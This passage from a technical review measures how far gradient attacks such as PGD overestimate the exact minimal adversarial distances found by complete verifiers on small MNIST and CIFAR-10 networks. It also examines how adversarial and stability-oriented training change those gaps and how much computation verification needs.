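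Bosman and colleagues compare networks with one another, not attacks with exact distances, but some of their findings help interpret the UG100 results. On 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no significant departure of the distances from a log-normal distribution, in which most distances are fairly short and a few are much longer. With about 200 images per network, the test could miss moderate departures. If the distances are roughly log-normal, though, the few long ones strongly influence the UG100 percentages, which compare means.

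They also found that the same image tends to be easy or hard to perturb on different networks. The rank correlation between two networks averages 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images. If the UG100 networks behave similarly, the nine results for each image partly measure the same thing, and the 35,000 cases contain less information than 35,000 independent ones would. Differences between classes could also distort an average. Bosman, Münz and colleagues report that on MNIST the distributions usually differ significantly from one class to another. This should have little effect on UG100 averages, because Marro and Lombardi drew nearly equal numbers of images from every class.

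Far fewer exact distances can still be informative. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues summarize a network by a low quantile of its distribution of distances, for example the distance that 95% of images exceed. In their experiments, about 200 images were enough to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust by this measure, or 100 if they assumed the distribution was log-normal. Computing a hundred exact distances may be feasible on a network where computing two thousand is not.

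Beyond MNIST, the verifiers settle fewer cases. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with standard training and 54% accuracy, Bosman and colleagues got no answer to any query for 30% of the test images, even with a faster verifier running on graphics cards. For another 44%, time-outs or memory errors left part of the range around the minimum unresolved. The verifier left fewer cases open on a residual network (a deeper type with shortcut connections between layers) that reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the search moved in steps of 1/255, and some images already had an adversarial example at the first step. For those images, the minimum is known only to lie between 0 and 1/255, so no one can calculate a percentage error.

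A solver that minimizes the distance directly doesn't depend on such steps. Bosman and colleagues mention one such solver, MarabouOpt, which came after UG100. It adapts the successor to Reluplex and solves more instances than MIPVerify on some benchmarks.

For $L_0$, which counts the altered pixels, a search over budgets loses no precision because the distance is always a whole number. If a verifier proves that no change to four pixels alters the label and then finds a change to five that does, the exact distance is five. *FocusBranch* (2026) verified networks at budgets of three to six pixels and completed 2,799 of 3,189 instances, most of them within a limit of 30 minutes each. The success rate fell from 99.8% at three pixels to 86.6% at five. The experiments don't report minimal distances, but running the verifier at successive budgets would produce them wherever the minimum is only a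 few pixels.

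## How many adversarial examples PGD misses at a fixed budget

Most published evaluations of robustness report robust accuracy at one budget ε, often measured with PGD, rather than distances. A complete verifier can check this figure too, with less work than computing distances, because it only has to decide whether each image has an adversarial example within ε. PGD's misses are the images for which the verifier finds an adversarial example and PGD doesn't.

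### From a distance error to a counting error

Suppose an attack overestimates every distance by exactly 10%, and the budget is 0.3. For an image with an exact minimal distance of 0.25, the attack distance is 0.275, so the evaluation correctly counts the image as vulnerable. For an exact distance of 0.28 the attack distance is 0.308, and the image counts as robust although it isn't. The cut-off is 0.3/1.1, or about 0.273, so the evaluation wrongly counts every image between 0.273 and 0.3 as robust. If the overestimate is $r$, written as a fraction, the miscounted images are those whose exact distance $d$ satisfies

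$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+r}<d\le\varepsilon.$$

The number of images in that range depends on how the distances are distributed. If 1,000 images have distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, then 500 are vulnerable at 0.3 and the attack misses about 45 of them, or 9%. The measured robust accuracy is then 4.5 percentage points too high. With the same 10% error, the attack could miss most of the vulnerable images if most of the distances lie just below 0.3, or none of them if no distances lie between 0.273 and 0.3.

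An attack's mean overestimate isn't enough to predict how many images it will miss at a fixed budget, because its error varies between images and many errors don't affect the count. If an attack finds a distance of 0.2 where the minimum is 0.1, it is off by 100%, but the image still counts as vulnerable at a budget of 0.3. Errors on images whose minimum distance is above 0.3 don't affect the count either, because those images are robust at that budget.

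### Exact counts on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with their MILP verifier on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets of 10,000 images each. They report the adversarial error, which is the share of images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some change within ε. PGD can't miss an image that is already misclassified, so a fair miss rate excludes those images.

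The main MNIST network is a small convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs. It uses certified training, which minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst loss within a budget ε, and a separate version is trained for each of four budgets. The version for ε = 0.1 misclassifies 189 clean images. PGD raises the number of errors to 411, and the verifier raises it to 438. PGD missed 27 (11%) of the 249 images that are correctly classified but vulnerable.

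The last column of the table gives this miss rate for every network they tested:

| Network and training | ε | Clean error | Adversarial error, PGD | Adversarial error, verifier | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% (exact) | 11% |
| Same architecture | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% (exact) | 18% |
| Same architecture | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% (exact) | 21% |
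| Same architecture | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% (exact) | 43% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% (exact) | 12% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 3–50% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 7–8% |
| Same architecture | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 34% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, certified | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 28–72% |
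| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

A range, as in both CIFAR-10 rows, means that the verifier reached its 20-minute limit on some images. The lower end counts those images as robust, and the upper end counts them as vulnerable. The verifier also found an adversarial example for every image that PGD broke, which is a check on the solver.

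The MNIST network with one hidden layer has the widest range, and its true error is probably nearer the lower end. When Tjeng and colleagues set 80% of its first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero, the clean error barely changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%. The verifier could then settle many more images, and the range narrowed to 15.03–18.26%. The altered network differs from the original, but it is hard to see why the original would be twice as vulnerable.

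PGD's misses look much smaller when measured as changes in robust accuracy. At ε = 0.1, PGD puts the robust accuracy of the small certified network at 95.89%, and the exact figure is 95.62%. That difference of 0.27 percentage points looks minor, even though PGD missed one vulnerable image in nine. At ε = 0.4, the two figures are 60.78% and 51.02%, and this gap of 9.76 points is a serious error by either measure.

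The rise from 11% to 43% is far too large to come from the choice of test images. But each budget was tested on a different network, so the rise reflects differences in training as well as in ε. Network size has no consistent effect. PGD missed a larger share of adversarial examples on the large certified network than on the small one at ε = 0.3, but a smaller share at ε = 0.1.

A miss rate of 43% is also hard to explain with the distance errors in the previous section. If the exact distances for the vulnerable images were spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, PGD would have to overestimate each one by 75% to miss 43% of them. Marro and Lombardi measured a mean overestimate of 11% for PGD on their MNIST networks. Either many of the exact distances here are close to 0.4, or PGD does much worse on these networks than on theirs.

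### Where the misses are

Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images for the four small certified networks by exact distance, in bins 0.01 wide, and calculated how often PGD succeeded in each bin from a single random start. PGD found nearly all the adversarial examples at short distances, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε.

The conversion above implies some decline in PGD's success rate as the exact minimal distance approaches $\varepsilon$. If PGD overestimated every distance by the same fraction $r$, it would succeed on every image with an exact distance up to $\varepsilon/(1+r)$ and on none beyond it. Because the error varies from image to image, the success rate falls gradually instead.

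Tjeng and colleagues explain the decline through basins of attraction. When the nearest adversarial example is well inside the budget, adversarial images probably fill more of the permitted region, so more starting points lead to one. When it is only just inside, adversarial images may occupy a single small part of the region.

More surprisingly, they found that at the same exact distance, PGD did worse on the networks trained for larger budgets, as long as the distance was well below the budget. An image with an adversarial example at 0.05 should be easier to break with a budget of 0.4 than with 0.1. Training for a large budget may make the gradients less informative, or starting far from the original image may hurt PGD. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changes both factors at once. In either case, the high miss rate at 0.4 can't come only from images whose exact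 distance is close to the budget.

### Training a network to look robust

The sharp decline near ε led Tjeng and colleagues to suggest that a network could be made to appear robust to PGD when it isn't by training it to have as many adversarial examples as possible at distances just below ε. They didn't build such a network, but Zhou, Shen and colleagues later built something close to it in *SoundnessBench* (2024), to test verifiers on images with known adversarial examples that ordinary attacks would not find first.

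One method plants adversarial examples during training. For half of the images in a training set, it chooses a random wrong label and a random perturbation that changes every input value by at least a set fraction of ε and at most ε. The training loss combines a term that pushes the network to give each planted image its wrong label with ordinary adversarial training on PGD examples.

These two goals conflict, so the training needs two adjustments. The first part of the loss stops rewarding the wrong label once it leads by a small margin, because a large lead made the planted images easier for attacks to find. The adversarial training also reuses PGD examples from several recent rounds, because a network trained on only the newest ones tended to lose its resistance to earlier ones. After training, Zhou and colleagues discard every planted example that a stronger attack can find.

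PGD with 1,000 restarts missed 206 adversarial examples hidden in 26 networks, as did AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks that needs no manual tuning. So a network can resist a very thorough gradient attack and still be vulnerable within the same budget. These networks are artificial, though, and nobody would expect ordinary training to hide adversarial examples this well.

### How far restarts close the gap

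The single-start results don't show how much restarts would help on an ordinary network. At ε = 0.4, one run of PGD found adversarial examples for 57% of the vulnerable images. If each start had an independent 57% chance on every image, ten starts would miss only $0.43^{10}$ of them, or about one in 4,600. But if PGD always succeeded on the same 57% of images and never on the rest, ten starts would miss 43%, the same as one start.

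Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. They attacked the same two CIFAR-10 networks as Tjeng and colleagues, first with two versions of PGD and then with AutoAttack. Each version of PGD used 500 random restarts of 1,000 steps and attacked each wrong label separately. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the images that survived.

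On the small convolutional network, the stronger attacks found adversarial examples for 1,071 correctly classified images. The verifier proved the other 5,015 robust, so these attacks missed none. The PGD run of Tjeng and colleagues had found adversarial examples for 909 images, so it missed 162 of the 1,071, or 15%. On the residual network, the stronger attacks found adversarial examples for 463 images, and the verifier proved 2,243 robust and left one undecided. The earlier PGD run had found 359, so it missed about 22%.

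Restarts and stronger attacks together therefore closed almost the whole gap on both networks. Zhang and colleagues changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much the restarts alone contributed. They also didn't include the MNIST network with the 43% miss rate, which would have been a harder test. Both CIFAR-10 networks used certified training, which makes it easier for a verifier to determine whether each image has an adversarial example within the budget.

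Six other networks, most of them adversarially trained, were harder. After the same attacks and the verifier, many images remained that nobody had either broken or proved robust:

| Network | ε | Broken by PGD and AutoAttack | Undecided | Undecided images broken by the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 2,271 | 616 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 |
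| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 2,069 | 914 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 26 |

The last column counts adversarial examples that both PGD with 500 restarts and AutoAttack missed. For MNIST A and B, these make up just over 1% of the images known to be vulnerable. This miss rate is much lower than the 11% to 43% for plain PGD on other MNIST networks, but it is only a lower bound. If all 616 undecided images for MNIST B were vulnerable, its miss rate would be 21%.

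### Searching on/off patterns instead of pixels

The new attack, BaB-Attack, uses branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and discards some of them, as MILP solvers do. It searches over the on/off patterns of the ReLUs rather than over images, as PGD does.

A verifier searches this tree of cases too, but it usually splits the case with the worst bound first. That suits a proof, which must cover every case, but it produces a wide, shallow tree. An adversarial example lies at the bottom of the tree, where every ReLU is fixed, so BaB-Attack is designed to go deep quickly. In each round it takes the most promising cases and splits each on eight more ReLUs, which gives 256 new cases for each one split. It then computes a lower bound on the margin in every new case, in large batches on a graphics card. A positive bound proves that a case contains no adversarial example, so the attack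 drops that case. It samples from the rest, favouring the most negative bounds, and passes some of the sampled cases to an MILP solver, which has far fewer ReLUs left to decide.

BaB-Attack also uses PGD's failed attempts. It keeps a pool of near misses, which are images within the budget that the network almost misclassifies. If a ReLU has the same state in all of them, the attack may assume it has that state in an adversarial example too. This assumption can be wrong, but it makes the remaining problem much smaller. A second search starts from one near miss, fixes the ReLU states shared by the whole pool, and lets the solver choose the others.

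This second search mattered most. On MNIST B, BaB-Attack broke 32 of the undecided images with all its parts, but only 10 without the search around near misses. Zhang and colleagues also tried starting PGD from the near misses, but this didn't help because PGD or a stronger attack had already optimized them. The adversarial examples were presumably in other polytopes that gradient descent could not reach from there.

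Other attacks on pixels broke very few of these images. The best of six was Square, which makes random square-shaped changes without using gradients. It broke 4 of the 47 undecided images on MNIST A and 3 of the 616 on MNIST B. A more compute-intensive version of AutoAttack broke two on MNIST A and none on MNIST B. A general-purpose MILP solver broke 20 images on each network, but its successes on MNIST B took an average of 37 minutes, compared with under three minutes for BaB-Attack.

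### PGD against verifiers in competition

Verifiers have improved since 2022, and the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP included a simple baseline, SuperSimple, that allows a direct comparison (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). SuperSimple runs PGD and then tries a quick proof without branching, so every counterexample it reports comes from PGD. A counterexample is an input that violates the property under test, which for an image classifier means an adversarial example.

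| Test problems | Counterexamples from the PGD baseline | Most from any verifier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 35 | 39 |
| MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers) | 126 | 127 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, certified training | 11 | 11 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 38 | 47 |
| SoundnessBench | 0 | 45 |

On the ordinary image classifiers, PGD found nearly all the adversarial examples that the best verifiers found. But the choice of problems may make PGD look better than it is. For CIFAR-100, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that were easy to prove robust and deliberately kept some with adversarial examples, which were probably found with an attack much like PGD. The verifiers also left about 40 of the 200 CIFAR-100 images undecided, and some of these could have adversarial examples too.

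PGD missed 9 of the 47 known counterexamples in the aircraft problems, although these networks have only five inputs. The properties in these problems cover broad ranges of flight conditions rather than small changes to one image, so PGD has a larger region to search.

The PGD baseline found none of the adversarial examples planted in SoundnessBench, as the benchmark's designers intended. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them. Its team had contributed the benchmark, which may have helped, but Vibecheck, a verifier from a different group, found 39. Adversarial examples that gradient attacks almost never find are therefore not necessarily hard to find for a method that searches on/off patterns.

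One set of competition problems tests whether PGD misses adversarial examples even with many restarts. It contains 200 CIFAR-10 images for two small vision transformers, which aren't built from ReLUs alone, with a budget of 1/255. Before the competition, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that PGD could break in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, along with those that were easy to prove robust. No verifier found an adversarial example for any of the 200 that remained, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them robust. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as robust, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other problems. Zhou and colleagues recount that Marabou had likewise reported every image in this set as robust in an earlier edition, and that the result turned out to be unsound. It is still uncertain whether PGD missed anything on the 77 images that α,β-CROWN didn't prove robust.

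## How adversarial training changes the gap

If an attack reports longer distances after adversarial training, the decision boundary may be farther from the images, or the network may have become harder to search, so that the attack misses adversarial examples that are still close. Suppose the attack distance for an image rises from 0.05 to 0.20. The exact minimal distance could have risen from 0.045 to 0.18, or it could still be 0.045. Telling these cases apart requires computing the exact distance.

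### The exact distance rises

Carlini and colleagues made this comparison under $L_\infty$, using the 35 instances that Reluplex solved on both the standard network and its adversarially trained copy:

| | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exact distance | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| Mean Carlini-Wagner distance | 0.042 | 0.180 |
| Average improvement by the solver | 12.3% | 11.2% |

Adversarial training made the mean exact distance 4.2 times as large. The paper calls this a 423% improvement, but 423% is the ratio of the two means, and the increase is 323%. The solver has ruled out any closer adversarial examples for these 35 instances, so no future attack can overturn the result. The attack distances would have given a factor of 4.3, so here the attack measured the benefit of the training almost correctly.

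The exact distance fell in 7 of the 35 instances, by 12.8% on average. If those seven started near the mean of 0.039, the other 28 distances must have risen about fivefold to produce the overall average. Each instance pairs an image with one of nine target labels, and how easy the image is to attack overall depends on the nearest label, so a fall in one instance doesn't necessarily make the image easier to attack.

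The factor of 4.2 may not be typical of all 90 instances, because Reluplex mostly solved the standard network's instances when an adversarial example was close, and those short distances could increase by the largest factors. Over all 90 instances, the mean of the best distances found rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3. This factor is also uncertain, because 52 of the standard network's instances are unsolved, compared with nine of the adversarially trained network's. Solving them would probably lower the standard network's mean more and so raise the factor.

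Adversarial training, which used $L_\infty$ perturbations, helped much less under $L_1$. The mean of the best $L_1$ distances rose only from 7.49 to 8.13, or about 8.5%. The true change could be quite different because almost all of the standard network's $L_1$ instances are unsolved, but there is no evidence here of a fourfold gain.

Bosman and colleagues confirm the $L_\infty$ result on other networks. Adversarial training significantly increased the verified distances for every fully connected network they tested, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic-sign photographs. Most of the distance distributions after adversarial training were not log-normal, although the distances on most of their standard MNIST networks were consistent with that shape. Estimating robustness from a few images by assuming a log-normal distribution is therefore less safe after adversarial training.

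### The attack error stayed level in one study and rose in the other

The solver's average improvement on the 35 instances barely changed, from 12.3% to 11.2%, so the Carlini-Wagner attack was about as accurate on both networks. Carlini and colleagues found no evidence of overfitting, in which a network resists the attack used in training but not other attacks.

The increase in the exact distances is stronger evidence of real robustness than the unchanged gap. The gap was measured with Carlini-Wagner, but the network was trained on PGD examples, so a direct test of overfitting would compare PGD's error before and after training. The exact distance is a lower bound for every possible attack, so its increase shows that the network became more robust.

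The attack error did increase in UG100, Marro and Lombardi's dataset. The table shows how much the strong attack pool overestimated the exact distance on each network, followed by the share of cases in which it came within 1/255 of that distance. "Stabilized" means adversarial training with pruning and the extra penalty for unstable ReLUs.

| Architecture | Overestimate: standard | Adversarial | Stabilized | Within 1/255: standard | Adversarial | Stabilized |
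|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1.51% | 2.48% | 2.14% | 98% | 81% | 84% |
| MNIST B | 3.38% | 4.34% | 4.80% | 97% | 75% | 68% |
| MNIST C | 4.52% | 8.76% | 4.84% | 97% | 49% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 1.62% | 4.42% | 0.26% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 1.44% | 3.17% | 1.38% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2.11% | 3.10% | 2.35% | 100% | 97% | 96% |

Adversarial training raised the overestimate on all six architectures, by factors between 1.3 and 2.7. If it had no effect, all six would rise by chance only once in 64 times. The six results aren't fully independent, because the architectures share test images within each dataset, but chance still seems an unlikely explanation. The overestimate also rose on all six with the balanced settings, which use different step sizes and far fewer steps, so it is unlikely that the strong settings just suited the standard networks better.

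The error also became slightly less predictable on every architecture. The largest change was on MNIST C, where $R^2$ fell from 0.996 to 0.981. The unexplained variance therefore rose from 0.4% to 1.9%, which roughly doubles the typical error of a corrected distance relative to the spread of the distances.

These errors are small next to a fourfold gain in robustness. On MNIST C, the worst case, the pool's distances are 4.52% too high before adversarial training and 8.76% too high after it. An evaluation that relied on the pool would therefore overstate the ratio of the two mean distances by

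$$\frac{1.0876}{1.0452}-1\approx 4.1\%.$$

That would matter for ranking two defences whose distances differ by a few percent, but not for deciding whether adversarial training works.

### Longer distances make absolute errors larger

On MNIST C, the drop from 97% to 49% in the share of cases within 1/255 of the exact distance looks much worse than the change in the overestimate. This is partly because 1/255 is a fixed margin, which is harder to stay within when distances are longer. An attack that is always 5% too high is within 1/255 at a distance of 0.04 but not at 0.12, so the share can fall sharply even if the attack's relative accuracy stays the same.

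MNIST B is probably an example of this. The share of cases outside 1/255 rose from under 3% to 25%, while the overestimate rose only from 3.38% to 4.34%. On MNIST C the overestimate almost doubled, so longer distances can't be the whole explanation there.

If adversarial training increased the exact minimal distances but left the attack's absolute error unchanged, the percentage overestimate would fall. The percentage rises only if the absolute error grows faster than the distances. For example, if the distances tripled and the percentage doubled, the absolute error would be six times as large.

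### Why the two studies differ

The results disagree partly because Carlini and colleagues average the individual gaps, while Marro and Lombardi compare mean distances. If we compare the means for the 35 instances, the overestimate rises slightly instead of falling slightly, from 7.7% on the standard network to 9.1% on the adversarially trained one.

But this rise is too small to trust. Because of rounding, the 7.7% could be anything from about 5% to 10%. The solver's tolerance can also hide more of the attack's error on the standard network, because the distances there are shorter. The data are compatible with a modest rise, a modest fall or no change.

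The sample is also small. If the individual gaps have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, which is plausible when some are near zero and others exceed 40%, the average of 35 independent instances has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two such averages has one of nearly 3 points. An increase by a quarter, from 12.3% to about 15.4%, would then be hard to distinguish from chance. The uncertainty is probably larger than this, because the instances come from at most ten images. A doubling like the one on MNIST C would probably still have been visible.

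An experiment that uses one attack instead of a pool could miss the effect of adversarial training, even if the pool's overestimate doubles. Suppose the distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack on a standard network are 10% too high, and adding the other attacks in a pool reduces this to 2%. If adversarial training adds 2 percentage points to the error of every attack, the pool's overestimate doubles to 4%, but the Carlini-Wagner overestimate rises only from 10% to 12%. An experiment with 35 instances would probably miss that increase. The averages that Marro and Lombardi publish for single attacks combine all three kinds of training, but UG100 contains the distances for each attack on each network, so anyone can check whether Carlini-Wagner alone gets worse.

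The training budgets don't easily explain why the two experiments differ. For UG100, Marro and Lombardi trained with budgets of 0.05 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. For the Reluplex experiment, Carlini and colleagues followed the method of Mądry and colleagues, who used 0.3 on MNIST. If training against larger perturbations made attacks less accurate, the gap should have risen in the Reluplex experiment, not in UG100. The budget may well matter, since PGD misses more adversarial examples on certified networks trained for larger budgets, but something else must then have offset its effect on the Reluplex network.

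The studies also differ in their attacks, which were targeted in the Reluplex study and untargeted in UG100. An untargeted attack can overestimate the minimal distortion by moving toward the wrong label, and the size of this error depends on how much farther away that label is than the nearest one. If adversarial training changes the spacing between the labels' boundaries, it could change the untargeted error without changing the targeted error. Neither study tested this.

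Selection could in principle explain the rise in UG100. Carlini and colleagues used only instances solved on both networks, whereas the UG100 averages include every instance the solver finished on each network. On MNIST C, it finished 86% of instances with standard training and 97% with adversarial training. If attacks do badly on the additional instances, the average would rise even if adversarial training did not make attacks less accurate. But assuming that solved and unsolved instances have similar minimal distances, selection could explain the whole difference on MNIST C only if the attack pool overestimated those distances by about 35% on the standard network's unsolved instances, nearly eight times its error on the solved ones.

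The solver finished every case on all of the CIFAR-10 C networks, so both averages cover the same 2,269 images, and the overestimate still rose from 2.11% to 3.10%. The rise in UG100 is therefore probably real, at least for these small networks and training budgets. The UG100 result is better evidence than the Reluplex result, which is too imprecise to contradict it.

### Why solvers often finish sooner

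Carlini and colleagues found that exact distances were easier to compute after adversarial training. Under $L_\infty$, Reluplex finished 81 of 90 instances on the adversarially trained network and 38 on the standard one. Under $L_1$, it finished 64 and 6, respectively. One would expect the opposite, because the solver has to rule out adversarial examples in a larger region and the binary search needs more rounds when it starts from a longer distance.

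They suspected that the adversarially trained network made less use of its ReLUs' non-linearity. To test this, they counted how many units switched on or off between each original image and its adversarial example. The difference between the two networks was not statistically significant, so they rejected the explanation.

The test doesn't rule out a closely related explanation. A solver's work depends on how many units could switch anywhere in the region, which comparing two images in it doesn't measure. The adversarial examples were about four times as far from the original images on the adversarially trained network. If a similar number of units switched over that longer distance, the network was closer to linear for a given size of perturbation.

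A unit in the first layer shows how this can happen. Let $s$ be its input for the original image and $w$ its weights. When every pixel can change by up to ε, and ignoring the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, the unit's input can take any value in the range

$$s-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\quad\text{to}\quad s+\varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

The unit is stable if this range doesn't include zero. Adversarial training tends to reduce $\|w\|_1$. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) shows this for a linear network, where an attacker can change an output by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so resisting the attack means keeping this bound small. This has the same effect as $L_1$ regularization, a standard training penalty that pushes many weights to zero. Xiao and colleagues also observed sparser weights in adversarially trained nonlinear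 networks.

The solver benefits if adversarial training shrinks the weights by a larger factor than it increases the search distance. Suppose a unit in a standard network has $s=0.5$ and $\|w\|_1=20$, and the search covers a distance of 0.04. The unit's input can range from $-0.3$ to 1.3, so it is unstable. After adversarial training, the search has to cover 0.16. If $\|w\|_1$ has fallen to 5, the range is the same as before and the unit is still unstable. If it has fallen to 3, the range is 0.02 to 0.98 and the unit is stable.

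This could explain why the evidence on larger networks is mixed. In UG100, adversarial training increased the share of solved cases on every architecture where the solver had left any unfinished:

| Architecture | Standard | Adversarial | Stabilized |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 95.4% | 99.6% | 82.5% |
| MNIST B | 74.6% | 85.7% | 75.6% |
| MNIST C | 86.2% | 97.3% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 81.2% | 82.5% | 92.7% |
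| CIFAR-10 B | 56.3% | 58.9% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Bosman and colleagues found the reverse. Adversarial training generally made verification take more computation and left more searches with part of the range around the minimum unresolved. They trained on MNIST with perturbation budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, much larger than the 0.05 in UG100, so the distances may have grown by more than the weights shrank. The budget is unlikely to be the only reason, since Reluplex did better on a network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues. However, that network had only 72 ReLUs, while some networks in Bosman and colleagues' study had 1,024 units per layer.

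Tjeng and colleagues state that adversarial training alone makes significantly more ReLUs stable. Their example is an MNIST network with 400 ReLUs, of which only 55 on average were unstable within a budget of 0.1. But they also applied $L_1$ regularization to its first layer, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

Xiao and colleagues compared adversarial training with and without $L_1$ regularization on an MNIST network with two convolutional layers. With adversarial training alone, the verifier could prove only 19 of the first 100 test images robust at a perturbation budget of 0.1, even with an hour for each. With $L_1$ regularization added, it proved 82% of the full test set robust with a limit of two minutes per image, and the average solving time fell from 2,970 seconds to 22. They didn't include a normally trained network, so the experiment shows that adversarial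 training alone wasn't enough to make verification practical, but not whether it helped.

### Training for stable ReLUs

Xiao and colleagues then went further and trained the network to keep its ReLUs stable. For each unit, they use interval arithmetic to estimate the lower bound $l$ and upper bound $u$ on its input within the training budget, and they add a penalty to the training loss:

$$-\tanh(1+u\,l).$$

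If the unit is clearly stable, $u$ and $l$ have the same sign, their product is large and positive, and the penalty is close to $-1$. If the unit is clearly unstable, the product is large and negative, and the penalty is close to 1. In one MNIST comparison, a strong version of this penalty cut the number of unstable units by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, while test accuracy fell by one percentage point.

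The "stabilized" networks in UG100 combine this penalty with adversarial training, $L_1$ regularization and the removal of small weights and rarely needed ReLUs. For five of the six architectures, the attack pool overestimated the minimal distance by less on these networks than on those trained with adversarial training alone. This is probably because stabilized networks have fewer unstable units, so the gradient has fewer abrupt changes between the image and the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 A, the pool's distances were on average only 0.26% above the solver's.

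That accuracy came with a large drop in correct classifications on CIFAR-10. The stabilized A network classified only 33% of test images correctly, compared with 51% for adversarial training alone, and the other two architectures lost 13 to 14 percentage points. On MNIST the loss was less than two points, but the overestimate fell substantially only on MNIST C, and it stayed above the figure for standard training on all three architectures.

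Surprisingly, the solver finished fewer cases on the stabilized MNIST networks than on those trained only adversarially. On MNIST A, the share fell from 99.6% to 82.5%, below even the standard network's 95.4%. The training budget may be responsible. The penalty encourages units to be stable within 0.05, but when an image has no adversarial example that close, the solver has to search past 0.05 to find the exact distance. Tjeng and colleagues found that on a certified network trained for a budget of 0.1, the number of unstable units rose sharply once perturbations exceeded 0.102. If the stabilized networks behave similarly, exact search becomes much harder beyond the training budget, even though verification at that budget is easy.

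## What small networks can and cannot say about large ones

The networks with known exact distances have between 72 and several thousand ReLUs, mostly in one to three hidden layers, while image classifiers in practical use can have millions. On the small networks of Marro and Lombardi, a pool of seven attacks overestimated the minimum by 2% to 5% on average. Larger networks differ in several ways that could change this error, and most of these differences would probably increase it.

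### Where the small-network results may mislead

Size and depth could push the error in either direction. The Carlini-Wagner error was larger on the deeper network in two small experiments. But large networks with standard training often have adversarial examples very close to the image. In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) found $L_\infty$ attack distances averaging 0.0052, or 1.3 brightness levels, on a 28-layer CIFAR-10 network. If few ReLUs switch over such a short distance, an attack's linear approximation is nearly correct. Croce and colleagues suggest that even weak attacks may be almost optimal on their CIFAR-10 networks, which were less robust than their other networks. Without exact distances on large networks, nobody can tell which effect is stronger.

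The published errors are probably too low because they leave out inputs that the solver couldn't finish. A ReLU that can switch on or off slows the solver and can also send a gradient attack in the wrong direction, so attacks may do worse on the missing inputs. None of the exact-distance studies tests this directly. There is no clear sign of a large bias, though, because the error Carlini and colleagues measured on solved instances only is within the range Weng and colleagues found on complete sets of images.

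Tuning also lowers the measured error, and Marro and Lombardi spent months choosing attack settings for small networks. Scionis and colleagues selected attack ensembles using 17 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), then ran them on 13 others. A score for how closely the ensembles matched the best known distances differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups. A good collection of attacks therefore doesn't need much tuning for each new network, at least if the network uses a familiar kind of defence.

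Untuned software can do much worse. Siedel and colleagues tested the attacks in a popular open-source library on 20 CIFAR-10 images. The library's version of DeepFool often returned large distances. Its PGD attacks continued after the label changed until they had used the whole perturbation budget. With a budget of 8/255, such a run would return a distance of about 0.031 even for an image with an adversarial example at 0.005. A simple loop of small PGD steps that stopped when the label first changed did better.

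The most serious omission from the exact-distance studies, which cover standard, adversarially trained and stabilized networks, is probably defences that hide or distort gradients. If a network rounds its pixel values before processing them, for example, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives a plain gradient attack no direction to move in. The attack distance can then be far too large while the exact distance barely changes. SoundnessBench shows that PGD can miss every planted adversarial example on a network built to make it fail, but it tests fixed budgets and does not measure the distance error. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles, which contain only gradient-based attacks, do not faithfully evaluate defences of this kind.

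### Searching linear regions on larger networks

When exact distances are unavailable, a stronger attack can still reveal some of a weaker attack's error. Croce and colleagues built such an attack by extending the polytope search that Croce and Hein had used on small networks.

The search starts on the far side of the decision boundary. For each of the few other labels that the network scores highest on the original image, the program takes the closest training image that the network correctly assigns to that label. It then runs a binary search along the line between the two images to find a point next to the boundary.

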